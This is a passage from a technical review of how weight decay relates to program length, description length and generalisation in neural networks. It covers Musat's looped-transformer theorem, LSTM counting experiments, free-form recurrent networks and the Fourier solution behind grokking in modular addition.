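The inner sum picks out the current column. The circuit then subtracts $\delta$ from every row and adds it back to the current one. Since the entries are either 0 or $\delta$, every other row ends at or below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero, leaving only the entry that the pointers mark. The column pointer moves one place on each pass, and the row pointer moves at the end of each row. This reading circuit needs about $11b$ more weights, which is negligible next to $k$ once $n$ is large enough.

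The network writes the entries into its context as it reads them. Another part of the network then decodes the program and runs it by simulating a Turing machine. This is the standard abstract model of a computer, which moves along a tape and rewrites one symbol at a time. The context serves as the tape, and attention fetches information from neighbouring positions. The simulator can run any program, so its size stays fixed as the programs get longer.

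### A program of a million bits

Suppose the shortest program for a function is $K = 1{,}000{,}000$ bits long. Then $\log_2 K$ is about 20, so the leading term $K/\log_2 K$ is equivalent to about 50,000 weights of the smallest size, $\delta$. If $\delta = 0.1$, their squared norm is about 500.

At this size Musat's construction needs far more. His formulas give a matrix with about 2,500 rows and 375,000 non-zero entries. The formula for $k$ is loose, but even the tightest count for a matrix of that size is about 146,000. The reading circuit adds about 28,000 weights, most of them of size 1. If $\delta = 0.1$ and $p = 2$, a weight of size 1 counts as much as 100 of the smallest weights. The circuit therefore adds more than 22,000 to the squared norm, while the 375,000 entries that hold the program add only about 3,800. The network also needs over six million passes to read the program before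 running it, and neither Kolmogorov complexity nor the weight norm counts this time.

A more efficient network may exist, but this construction approaches the limit very slowly. The program would need about $10^{113}$ bits for the formula's $k$ to come within 10% of $n/\log_2 n$, whereas the programs for modular addition and $a^nb^n$ have perhaps a hundred bits. Because the theorem describes a limit, it guarantees nothing about any single function. For a very simple function, the weights of the simulator alone could exceed the leading term many times over.

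### Near-optimal compression

Musat's corollary connects the theorem to the minimum description length principle. Let $\ell(f)$ be the number of bits needed to describe the training data given $f$, and let $\mathcal{N}(f)$ be the smallest value of $\|\theta\|_p^p$ among networks that compute $f$. A norm penalty and MDL minimise, respectively,

$$\ell(f) + \lambda\,\mathcal{N}(f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell(f) + K(f).$$

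Let $C^*$ be the lowest possible MDL total. If $\lambda$ is close to $\delta^{-p}\log_2 C^*$, then as the tasks become more complex, the function that minimises the penalised loss has an MDL total whose ratio to $C^*$ approaches 1.

This choice of $\lambda$ compensates for the logarithm in the theorem. The norm in units of the smallest weight is about $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$, and multiplying it by $\log_2 C^*$ gives roughly $K(f)$ when $\log_2 K(f)$ is close to $\log_2 C^*$. The two logarithms are not close when $K(f)$ is much smaller than $C^*$, but then the weight penalty and $K(f)$ are both too small to matter. When $C^*$ is a million bits, each of the smallest weights adds about 20 bits to the loss, roughly the number needed to write down its position.

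Nobody knows $C^*$ before training, and Musat calls this an oracle condition. But $C^*$ affects $\lambda$ only through its logarithm, so guessing ten million bits instead of one million raises $\lambda$ by about a sixth. An error in $\lambda$ itself is more serious. If $\lambda$ is twice the right value, the argument guarantees only a description at most about twice as long as the best one. The right value is also $m$ times smaller if the training code averages the loss over $m$ examples instead of summing it.

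Even with the right $\lambda$, near-optimal compression does not guarantee an exact solution. In the earlier $a^nb^n$ example, replacing the correct probability 0.7 with the sample frequency 0.687 lengthened the description by about 25 bits, which is only 1.5% of the roughly 1,670 bits that the golden network and the data take together. A guarantee about the ratio of two description lengths could easily allow such an error. Penalising description length directly can give a stronger guarantee. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that transformers have objectives whose minimisers compress optimally up to an additive constant.

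The same description of a network also yields a bound on its errors. If a network that halts on every input fits all $m$ training examples, then with high probability its error rate on new examples is below roughly

$$\frac{N\log_2 N + O(N)}{m}.$$

For $N = 50{,}000$, the leading term alone requires about 7.8 million examples to guarantee an error rate below 10%. The bound grows only slightly faster than $N$, while Bartlett's grows with the weights raised to a power that depends on depth. But like Bartlett's, it applies only to the training distribution.

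### Precision, loops and global minima

The theorem needs fixed precision because otherwise a single small weight could hold unlimited information. Fixed precision also removes the difference between L1 and L2 penalties. With ordinary weights, an L2 penalty favours replacing one weight of 1 with ten weights of 0.1 that do the same job, because the sum of squares falls from 1 to 0.1. If weights must be multiples of $\delta$, they can't be split into pieces smaller than $\delta$. Almost all the non-zero weights in the theorem's smallest-norm networks have exactly this size, so the penalty is effectively a count of the non-zero weights, whatever the value of $p$. The squared norm of an ordinary trained network isn't such a count, because the network has many small weights of different sizes.

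Musat justifies the assumption partly by pointing out that computers store weights with a limited number of bits. But an ordinary 32-bit weight can hold more information in its value than the roughly 20 bits its position carries in the million-bit example. The theorem ignores the values only because positions carry more bits as the network grows.

Loops matter because a network without them performs a fixed number of steps, so it cannot run an arbitrary program. The transformers that Power and colleagues trained on modular arithmetic have no loops. Reusing the same weights at every symbol, as the recurrent networks of Lan and colleagues do, is not enough, because the theorem also requires a memory that can keep growing. Musat expects the result to hold for most looped networks that have fixed precision and can simulate any Turing machine. These include transformers that write out intermediate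 steps before answering, since each symbol they write becomes input for the next pass.

For anyone training a network, the most serious restriction is that the theorem applies only to global minima, as Musat acknowledges. The theorem implies that no training method can always find the smallest-norm network. This is because the theorem also holds for networks that output one particular string. If a method always found the smallest-norm network for a string, that network's norm would give an estimate of the string's Kolmogorov complexity, with a relative error that shrinks to zero as the strings get more complex. No algorithm can produce such estimates. Training might still succeed on simple tasks, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will.

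### Random weights

If the smallest-norm network computes the simplest function, random networks with mostly small weights might also tend to compute simple functions. This would strengthen the case for treating weight decay as a prior belief, because the whole prior would favour short programs, not just its peak. Musat examined this idea for looped transformers of growing size, drawing every weight independently from the same distribution, and got a partly negative result.

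The outcome depends on $\mu$, the limit of the expected number of non-zero weights. If $\mu$ is infinite, the probability of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed value falls to zero. If $\mu$ is finite, almost no network ever produces output. To emit a symbol or halt, a network needs at least one unit with a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero connection to the output. If a network has $d$ weights, of which $\mu$ are non-zero on average, the probability that it has such a unit is at most $2\mu^2/d$. With an average of 100 non-zero weights among a million, this probability is at most 2%.

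Musat also considered assigning each function a prior probability that falls exponentially with its smallest norm. These probabilities sum to infinity because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, while their probabilities fall exponentially only in $K/\log_2 K$. The negative result is partial because he did not study which programs the networks compute when $\mu$ is infinite, or what happens if the size of the network is random.

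In networks without loops, random weights favour simple functions. Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes drawing the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times and recording the function it computed on all 128 strings of seven bits. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, measured by how well a standard compression algorithm shortens the list of 128 outputs. With tanh units, the preference for simple functions weakened when the standard deviation of the weights rose from 1 to 8, and networks that started training from the larger weights generalised worse on simple functions. With ReLU units, the size of the weights made little difference. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains that the preference breaks down in tanh networks once the variance of the weights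 exceeds a threshold.

Papers disagree about how much Kolmogorov complexity explains here. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is sceptical, arguing that any predictor one can build corresponds to a computable measure of description length, such as the compression measure in these experiments. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, is more hopeful and derives an error bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks that also covers inputs from outside the training distribution. Such a bound does not depend on finding the weight setting with the smallest norm, because Bayesian learning averages over all plausible settings.

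### Networks without loops

For networks that perform a fixed number of steps, other results link the size of the weights to measures of simplicity other than program length. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum, to circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks that correspond one-to-one to logical formulas.

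| Result | Network | Measure of the weights | Measure of simplicity | Accuracy of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musat | Looped transformer with fixed precision | Sum of $\lvert w\rvert^p$ | Program length $K$ | Ratio to $K/\log_2 K$ approaches 1 |
| Jacot | Residual network of any size | Sum of absolute weights, scaled by their influence | Circuit size | Up to squaring the size |
| Mingard and colleagues | Two layers with first-layer weights -1, 0 or 1 | Squared norm of the first layer | Formula length | Exact |

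Jacot does not use the ordinary weight norm. The simplest version of his measure is

$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i|\,\Big\|\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial\theta_i}\Big\|,$$

which multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output depends on it. Unlike the L2 norm, this sum stays the same when a ReLU unit is rescaled, because the output becomes ten times less sensitive to a weight that grows tenfold. The proof itself requires a more complicated measure $R$ of the same general kind.

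If $R$ is small, most connections in a large network can be removed. Random pruning leaves about $R^2/\epsilon^2$ of them while changing the output by at most about $\epsilon$, and a circuit of similar size can then simulate the pruned network. For $R = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, about 10,000 connections remain, however large the original network was. Conversely, Jacot shows how to turn good circuits into networks with a small $R$, but converting a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates. If the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising $R$ guarantees only a circuit of up to about a million gates. Jacot suspects that this worst case may arise only for functions whose best circuits have highly irregular intermediate steps.

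The measure also mixes circuit size with smoothness. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some point has a tiny circuit but fails the smoothness condition. A short program can also need a large circuit, because the circuit has to contain every step that the program runs in a loop. Jacot notes that circuit size and program length differ most when the running time is much larger than the program length. He does not prove that gradient descent reaches an approximately smallest circuit, and leaves this for future work.

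The formulas in Mingard and colleagues' work consist of clauses joined by OR, where each clause joins some inputs or their negations by AND. For example, "($x_1$ and not $x_2$) or ($x_2$ and not $x_1$)" is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. Inputs appear in it four times, so its length is 4. Each hidden unit in the network represents one clause. Its weight on an input is 1 if the clause contains the input, -1 if the clause contains the input's negation, and 0 if the clause leaves the input out. A fixed bias ensures that the unit is active only when the whole clause is true. The squared norm of the first layer is the number of non-zero weights, which equals the length of the formula. The smallest squared norm for a function is therefore the length of its shortest formula.

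Formula length can be far greater than program length. For example, a short program computes the parity of $k$ bits (their sum modulo 2) for any $k$, but the shortest formula for parity has length $k2^{k-1}$, which is 32 for four bits and 448 for seven.

Mingard tested the effect of a norm penalty on networks with seven inputs, training on between 16 and 96 of the 128 possible input strings. Because the weights take only a few values, the main experiments used a random search that accepts a change more readily if it lowers the training error or, with weight decay, the norm. Weight decay improved test accuracy for parities of up to four bits, and on four bits the network learned exactly the shortest formula, which has eight clauses. Beyond four bits the penalty did not help. Mingard attributes this to the size of the required formula, which makes the function too improbable for the penalty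 to compensate. A greedy search closer to gradient descent gave similar learning curves, although Mingard cautions that neither method captures everything about ordinary training.

A more thorough search would not help with seven-bit parity either. Each of the 64 clauses in its formula covers a single input string. If training holds out a string whose correct output is 1, the network can drop that string's clause, save seven non-zero weights and still fit every training example, but it will get the held-out string wrong. In four-bit parity, three of the seven inputs are irrelevant, so each clause covers eight strings. When training uses half the strings, the chance that all eight of a clause's strings are held out is only about 1 in 320, so dropping a clause almost always causes an error on the training data.

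## Do exact solutions to formal-language tasks survive training with weight decay?

In experiments so far, exact solutions to formal-language tasks have mostly not survived an L2 penalty. Lan and colleagues and Abudy and colleagues took networks that solve such tasks exactly, and both groups found that networks that make mistakes had a lower penalised loss. In some tests, this happened because the penalty was so strong that it would have ruined any network able to count. In others, a flawed network fitted a small training sample better than the exact one did, and the penalty was either too weak to offset this or also lower for the flawed network.

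### How an LSTM counts

An LSTM stores a number $c$ in each of its memory units and updates it after every symbol:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t.$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value the unit keeps, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new value $g_t$ it adds. To recognise $a^nb^n$, a unit can count the $a$'s that have no matching $b$ yet. Both gates should then equal 1, while $g_t$ should be 1 for each $a$ and -1 for each $b$.

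The gates are sigmoids, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which approach 1 as $x$ grows but never reach it. An LSTM therefore counts reliably only if its gates are saturated, meaning that their inputs are large enough to make them practically equal to 1. This requires large weights. A unit with a forget gate of $\sigma(5) \approx 0.993$ keeps only about 51% of a count after 100 steps, while a unit with a forget gate of $\sigma(10)$ keeps about 99.5%.

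The error also grows roughly with the square of the string's length. Suppose both gates fall short of 1 by a small $\delta$. While the network reads $n$ $a$'s and then $n$ $b$'s, the unit's count averages about $n/2$ over the $2n$ steps, so it loses about $n^2\delta$ in total. With one $b$ left to read, the count should be 1 but is only about $1 - n^2\delta$. If the count is too close to zero, the network predicts the end of the string one symbol early.

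Weight decay works against saturation. A saturated sigmoid is almost flat, so a slightly smaller input hardly changes the data loss. The gradient of that loss therefore barely opposes the decay, and the input can keep shrinking until predictions on the training strings get worse. If the longest training string has $n = 21$, an input of about 7 is enough to count all of them, and a larger input helps only with longer strings. In the linear network of Krogh and Hertz, weight decay improved generalisation by removing components of the weights that were not needed to fit the training data. In an LSTM counter, however, the solution is exact only if the weights are larger than the training strings require.

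### A golden LSTM and 3,360 trained ones

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues showed how to set an LSTM's weights so that it counts. Lan and colleagues used this method to build a golden network for $a^nb^n$ by hand. The network has three memory units and 108 weights, most of them zero. One unit keeps the count and the other two hold a constant 1. A set of gates passes a different unit to the output layer depending on whether the network has just read the start marker, an $a$ or a $b$. To saturate the gates, Lan and colleagues chose the constant 127, the largest integer that fits in seven bits, and doubled it in three places.

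They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, which varied the training set size, random seed, starting weights and penalty (none, or L1 or L2 with a strength of 0.1, 0.5 or 1). The configurations also varied dropout, which switches off random units during training, and early stopping, which ends training once the loss on a separate validation set stops improving. All the runs used Adam with any penalty added to the loss, so the decay was coupled.

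The network with the lowest validation loss was trained without a penalty or dropout, and training stopped after two epochs without improvement. The longest string in its training set had $n = 21$, yet it handled every string up to $n = 72$. At $n = 73$ it predicted the end one $b$ too early, which is the error a leaking counter makes. One of its memory units had learned to count, but imperfectly.

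Lan and colleagues tested accuracy on all strings up to $n = 1{,}500$, counting only the predictions that have a single right answer, which begin once the network has read the first $b$. The best trained network got 77.3% of these right, and the golden network got all of them right. Gradient descent had therefore found a counter that works at more than three times the length of its training strings, but not an exact solution. Weiss and colleagues had seen a similar result with a trained LSTM, which began to fail at $n = 256$.

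### The loss around the golden LSTM

To see which networks have the lowest loss under each objective, Lan and colleagues computed the objective on a grid of 51 by 51 points around the golden network and another around the best trained one. Each grid spans two random directions in the space of weights. The table gives the lowest loss on each grid and the test accuracy of the network at that point.

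| Objective | Strength | Lowest loss near golden | Accuracy there | Lowest loss near trained | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss only | – | 0.358 | 100% | 0.358 | 77.3% |
| With L1 | 0.1 | 250 | 100% | 16.7 | 77.2% |
| With L1 | 1 | 2,480 | 0% | 163 | 0.13% |
| With L2 | 0.1 | 37,200 | 99.87% | 42.3 | 77.2% |
| With L2 | 1 | 372,000 | 99.87% | 420 | 70.4% |
| MDL | – | 3,920 | 100% | 5,880 | 78.0% |

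Both networks have the same data loss to three decimals, so the penalty determines which one scores better. With an L2 penalty of 0.1, the golden network's neighbourhood scores almost 900 times worse than the trained one's. Replacing L2 with minimum description length (MDL) reverses the ranking. Lan and colleagues conclude that the objective prevents LSTMs from finding exact solutions, and that more thorough training would not help.

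The accuracy of 99.87% near the golden network is probably worse than it looks. The 1,500 test strings contain 1,125,750 symbols with a single right answer, of which 1,500 are end markers. If the score pools all these symbols, a network that always predicts $b$ and never ends a string would also score 99.87%. A network that gets only the end markers right would score 0.13%, the same as the L1 row.

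However, the L2 results show little about how the penalty trades off against the data. Multiplying the penalty's strength by ten multiplies the lowest loss near the golden network by ten and leaves the accuracy at that point unchanged. This would be expected if the lowest point were just the grid point with the smallest norm and the data loss were too small to matter.

The MDL result is also weaker than it looks. The golden network consists mostly of zeros and whole numbers, and a random step turns nearly all of its non-zero weights, and many of its zeros, into long fractions. These take more bits to encode, so almost any network with such round weights would be the lowest point on its grid, even if it computed the wrong rule. The comparison with the trained network does not have this problem, but it involves only two networks. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their exploration is not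 exhaustive and that, under either objective, networks with better scores could lie elsewhere.

### Was the penalty too strong?

The golden LSTM is far from the smallest network that can count. The squares of the weights inside its memory cell sum to $25\times127^2$, or about 403,000, and the output layer adds only about 1,100. With a smaller constant in place of 127, the same construction gives the following, in exact arithmetic:

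| Constant | Count left after 100 steps | First string miscounted | Squared norm of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | $n = 10$ | 1,700 |
| 10 | 99.5% | $n \approx 115$ | 3,600 |
| 16 | 99.999% | $n \approx 2{,}300$ | 7,500 |
| 127 | 100% | $n \approx 10^{27}$ | 404,000 |

A constant of 10 would cut the squared weights in the cell about 160-fold, but the network would miscount many of the test strings. A constant of 16 is large enough to count them all correctly, and it makes the whole network's squared norm over 50 times smaller than the golden network's. With 18, the gates round to exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the count doesn't leak at all. The norm could fall further without changing the function. For example, LSTM code normally adds two biases for each gate, so splitting a bias of 127 equally between them would halve its contribution to the squared norm.

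Even so, a counter with a constant of 16 still has a much larger squared norm than the trained network, whose L2 scores correspond to about 420. Since their data losses are nearly equal, L2 would still prefer the trained network at most strengths. For the golden network as published, the limit is extremely low. Both data losses round to 0.358, so the golden network's advantage on the data, if it has one, is less than 0.001. It could therefore have the lower penalised loss only if the strength were below about

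$$\frac{0.001}{372{,}000-420} \approx 2.7\times10^{-9},$$

or 3 in a billion. With a constant of 16 the limit rises to about 1.4 in ten million. These limits are so low partly because the data loss here is an average over symbols. If it were a sum over the roughly 5,400 symbols in the training set, they would be about 5,400 times higher.

The weakest penalty in the experiment had a strength of 0.1. A network whose weights are all zero gives each of the three symbols a probability of one third, so its data loss is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, and its penalty is zero. At a strength of 0.1, its total loss is about 40 times lower than that of the best network near the trained one. Even a network that predicted as well as the data allow would have a higher total loss than the all-zero network if its squared norm exceeded 7.4. The 1,440 configurations with an L2 penalty therefore favored networks with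 weights close to zero, and their failure to produce the best counter does not show what a weaker penalty would have done.

### Starting the search from a golden network

Abudy and colleagues tested the objective more directly by starting a search algorithm from golden networks and checking whether it kept them. Abudy (2025) reports the same results in a master's thesis, *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, and notes that this approach avoids computing the objective for every possible network.

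The networks were free-form recurrent networks, in which any unit can connect to any other and each has its own activation function. Such a network can count with a ReLU or linear unit that feeds its value back to itself with a weight of 1, so it needs no saturated gates. The golden network for $a^nb^n$ has a published squared norm of only 15. This is the sum of the squares of four connection weights, 2, -3, 1 and 1, and evidently leaves out the biases, one of which is -15. These golden networks therefore avoid the main weakness of the LSTM test, which was that its exact solution had needlessly large weights.

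Besides $a^nb^n$, the six tasks included $a^nb^nc^n$, which requires two counters, and Dyck-1, the language of balanced brackets. Dyck-2 has two kinds of bracket, so a network needs a stack to remember which kind to close next. The arithmetic task used nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and Toy English used sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep", some with relative clauses.

Two of the experiments used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly picks two networks at random from a population and replaces the lower-scoring one with a randomly altered copy of the other. In the architecture search, the alterations could add or remove units and connections, change activation functions and adjust weights, and the population began with one golden network among random ones. In the weight-only search, every network began as a copy of the golden one and only weights and biases could change. Each search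 ran on 250 processor cores for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours and used 500 training strings.

To measure generalisation, Abudy and colleagues computed the average number of bits each network needs for a test string and compared it with the lowest average any network could achieve. The table shows the excess as a percentage. A dagger marks networks that assigned zero probability to a symbol that occurred.

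| Task | Architecture search: MDL | L2 | No penalty | Weight-only search: MDL | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 0.1 | 11.4† | 13.0† | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 0.0 | 3.2† | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 10.7† | 15.1† | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 21.3† | 12.5† | 0.0 | 11.2† | 19.5† |
| Arithmetic | -0.4 | 1.4† | 7.0† | 0.1 | 5.1† | 21.3† |
| Toy English | 2.0† | 21.0† | 39.4† | 0.8 | 39.3† | 38.4† |

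Networks marked with a dagger have an infinite true excess. To get a finite number, Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero probability with $10^{-10}$, so each such error adds 33 bits. If a network makes one of these errors in one string out of a thousand, its excess on $a^nb^n$ rises by about 1.1 percentage points. The larger percentages in the table therefore depend heavily on the choice of $10^{-10}$, but giving a possible symbol zero probability is still a mistake about the rule.

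### Why L2 gave up the exact solutions

The architecture search on $a^nb^n$ shows the effect of L2 most clearly. The search under L2 replaced the golden network, whose squared norm was 15, with one whose squared norm was 2.92. The new network fitted the training strings better, using 1,515 bits instead of 1,532, because it had overfitted to chance patterns in the sample. Its test score was 11.4% worse than the best possible, and its description took 600 bits, compared with 139 for the golden network. The golden network therefore has the better MDL score, because the new one adds 461 bits to the description and saves only 17 on the data.

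With L2, four of the six architecture searches and all six weight-only searches found a network with both a lower data loss and a smaller norm than the golden network. Such a network has a lower total loss than the golden network at any penalty strength. Abudy and colleagues don't give the strength they used in the genetic searches, but a bad choice would not explain these results.

The argument applies to the golden networks used here, and other exact networks may have smaller norms. But every exact network gives the true probabilities, so they all have the same data loss, which is higher than that of an overfitted network. L2 would select an exact network only if its norm were enough smaller than those of the overfitted networks to make up for its worse fit. Nobody has shown whether such a network exists for these tasks.

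L2 did little or no harm in the weight-only search on $a^nb^n$ and $a^nb^nc^n$, where its scores match those of MDL to one decimal place. Removing the penalty also made almost no difference on these tasks. Their golden networks are small and, with a fixed architecture, leave little room to memorise. The golden networks for Dyck-2, arithmetic and Toy English are larger and leave more room, and the L2 results there were much worse.

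In the genetic searches, L2 gave a smaller excess than no penalty in four of the six architecture searches and five of the six weight-only searches. In arithmetic with a fixed architecture, for example, it reduced the excess from 21.3% to 5.1%. The comparison slightly favours the runs without a penalty, because Abudy and colleagues capped the description length of those networks at three times that of the golden network. In these experiments, then, networks moved away from the exact solution mainly because they were fitting a small sample ever more closely. L2 usually reduced this overfitting but did not reliably prevent it.

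Each result comes from a single random seed and a single training sample. Differences such as 1.2% against 1.3% are therefore too small to interpret, and larger ones may also change from run to run. The gap between L2 and MDL is more convincing because MDL did at least as well as L2 in all twelve comparisons.

### Exactness under MDL

MDL did not always keep the exact solution. In the architecture search on Dyck-2, it replaced a golden network of 579 bits with an inexact one of 327 bits. The new network needed about 9 more bits to encode the training strings, and its test score was 2% worse than the optimum. Its total was still about 243 bits lower, so the replacement was correct under MDL. If the extra bits per string stayed the same, the training sample would have to be almost 30 times larger before the golden network had the lower total.

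In Toy English, the MDL search found a network whose description was less than half as long as the golden network's and which fit the training data very slightly better. However, it assigned zero probability to at least one symbol that occurred in the test data. Abudy and colleagues' claim that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations is therefore too strong for the architecture search, though their weight-only results come closer to supporting it.

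The test cannot confirm that a network counts correctly on long strings. It includes strings far longer than any in training, but weights each string by its true probability. All the strings with $n$ above 40 together have a probability of less than one in a million. A network could make a 33-bit error on every one of them and its excess would rise by less than 0.001 percentage points. An excess of 0.1%, under either L2 or MDL, therefore does not show whether the network counts correctly on these strings.

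For the two bracket languages, the test covers only strings of up to 10 symbols, although training strings could have up to 200. A poor score on this test means the network gives wrong probabilities for short strings. This is a serious failure for a network that started out exact, but it differs from losing count at $n = 73$. Lan and colleagues measured that second kind of failure, since long strings dominate their accuracy score.

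### Gradient descent from the golden weights

The genetic searches don't show whether gradient descent would behave better. Abudy and colleagues tested this on the three tasks for which they had golden networks with only differentiable activation functions, since gradient descent needs a slope to follow. They could not include MDL because the code length of a fraction jumps up and down as a weight changes, which gives no useful slope. They trained the networks with Adam for 1,000 epochs, using a learning rate of 0.0001 and an L2 penalty with a strength of 1.

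| Task | Test excess at the start | After training, no penalty | After training, L2 | Training excess, no penalty | Training excess, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | -0.1% | 0.0% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% | -0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

L2 did worse than no penalty in all three tasks, whereas in the genetic searches it usually did better. It also failed differently in $a^nb^nc^n$ and Dyck-1, where the networks trained with L2 got worse on the training strings as well as the test strings, so overfitting was not the cause. The penalty had pulled the networks away from weights that fitted the data, which suggests that it was too strong.

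The runs show which direction training moves, but probably not where it ends. Adam usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. If each epoch made one update, a weight of 15 could have moved by only about 0.1 over the whole run. A stronger penalty would not necessarily have helped find the end point, because Adam divides each gradient by its typical size. Once the penalty dominates the gradient, making it ten times stronger hardly changes the step.

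An L2 penalty pulls on every non-zero weight even when the fit is perfect, so training was bound to move the networks some distance from the golden weights. Abudy and colleagues are right that the golden networks are not local minima of the penalised loss, but the networks might have settled nearby with their counting mechanisms intact, particularly under a weak penalty. Finding out would require longer runs at a range of penalty strengths, with several seeds and a test in which long strings count substantially towards the score.

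### Can better search repair the objective?

Abudy and colleagues argue that a search method cannot repair a flawed objective, even if stopping short of the objective's minimum sometimes helps. In their view, gradient descent therefore cannot make up for the faults of an L2 penalty, although it often generalises well in practice.

Some of the LSTM results fit this account. Lan and colleagues compared their best network, which had stopped early, with the best one trained without early stopping, dropout or a penalty. The longer-trained network had a slightly lower data loss (0.357 vs. 0.358) but a lower test accuracy (65% vs. 77%). The genetic searches also support this account, since a more thorough search would only have been better at finding the overfitted networks that score better under L2.

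Even without a weight penalty, the minimum of the data loss can differ from the exact solution. Lan and colleagues describe a 2023 result by El-Naggar and colleagues, who derived the exact conditions under which a simple recurrent network with a single ReLU layer counts. They showed that the counting solution does not coincide with the minimum of either of two common losses, cross-entropy and mean squared error. To count, the network must feed its value back with a weight of exactly 1, and its steps for $a$ and $b$ must cancel exactly. If the feedback weight is 0.99, only 37% of a count remains after 100 steps. Lan and colleagues could not find equally precise conditions for the more complicated LSTM, so their own evidence is mostly empirical.

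The reply is less persuasive for the gradient-descent runs and the LSTM grid. Changing the strength of a penalty changes the objective, and these experiments tested only strengths of 0.1 or more. They show that L2 is a bad objective for counting at those strengths, but not that every weaker L2 penalty is worse than none. The genetic searches suggest that the penalty can reduce overfitting even when it does not preserve the exact solution.

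There is better evidence that a suitable objective can lead to exact solutions when the search does not start from one. In 2022 Lan, Geyer, Chemla and Katzir used a genetic algorithm to evolve free-form recurrent networks under MDL. They reported that the resulting networks were correct for every string of $a^nb^n$, Dyck-1 and $a^nb^mc^{n+m}$, in which the number of $c$'s equals the number of $a$'s and $b$'s together. The search did not find an exact network for Dyck-2, which Abudy and colleagues attribute to the limits of the search. By contrast, Lan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no network trained by gradient descent shown to do well on such languages at lengths orders of magnitude beyond its training strings. Because the evolved and gradient-trained networks differ in both objective and search method, this comparison does not show that MDL alone is responsible for the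 exact solutions.

More training data would reduce overfitting to accidental frequencies, since the minimum of the data loss approaches the true distribution as the sample grows, but it would do much less to preserve a counter. With the distribution used here, the longest of 1,000 strings typically has $n$ of about 20, and the longest of a million has $n$ of about 40. An LSTM needs to add only about 1.4 to the input of its gates to count twice as far, so even a thousandfold increase in data would do little to keep the gates saturated under weight decay. Modular addition is different because its table is finite and a random half of it already involves every number.

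## How does weight decay lead to generalisation in modular arithmetic?

Weight decay can make a network generalise in modular arithmetic because, with enough training examples, computing the rule takes smaller weights than memorising the examples. The network usually memorises first because that is quicker to learn. Training can then lower the penalised loss further by gradually replacing the memorising solution with one that computes the rule. Researchers developed this explanation in 2022 and 2023. Later theoretical work has proved parts of it in simpler settings and shown that the training loss need not be close to zero while the network is learning to generalise.

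### The Fourier solution

The generalising solution that these networks learn treats numbers as angles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked it out by analysing the weights of a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. It is easier to follow modulo 5, where the five numbers sit on a circle 72° apart. To add 3 and 4, a network can do the following:

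1. It turns each number into an angle, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It adds the angles, which gives 504°. A full turn is 360°, so this is the same as 144°, the angle for 2. Going round the circle has the same effect as taking the remainder.
3. It compares the result with the angle for each possible answer $c$. The score for $c$ is the cosine of the difference, which is 1 if the angles agree and smaller otherwise.
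4. It does the same at another frequency, where neighbouring numbers are 144° apart instead of 72°, and adds the scores.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 72° per number | -0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | -0.81 |
| Score at 144° per number | 0.31 | -0.81 | 1 | -0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | -0.5 | -0.5 | 2 | -0.5 | -0.5 |

The network has only the cosines and sines to work with, so it adds the angles by means of the identities

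$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b),$$
$$\sin(\omega(a+b)) = \sin(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) + \cos(\omega a)\sin(\omega b).$$

Here $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ is the angle per number at frequency $k$. For 3 and 4 at 72°, the first identity gives $(-0.81)(0.31) - (-0.59)(-0.95) = -0.81$, the cosine of 144°. The attention layer and the ReLU units approximate these products. The output layer then computes each score as a weighted sum:

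$$\cos(\omega(a+b-c)) = \cos(\omega(a+b))\cos(\omega c) + \sin(\omega(a+b))\sin(\omega c).$$

With a larger modulus, a single frequency still gives the right answer the highest score, but some wrong answers come very close. Modulo 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35 it scores -0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies separates it clearly from the right answer. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

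Their best evidence that the network works this way comes from removing parts of it. The intact network had a loss of $2.4\times10^{-7}$. When they removed the directions that carry the five frequencies to the output layer, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. When they instead kept the five frequencies and removed all other components of the output, the loss was 70% lower than the intact network's. Every network that generalised after they trained it with weight decay used some version of this solution, including networks with two layers and networks trained with other prime moduli.

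### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

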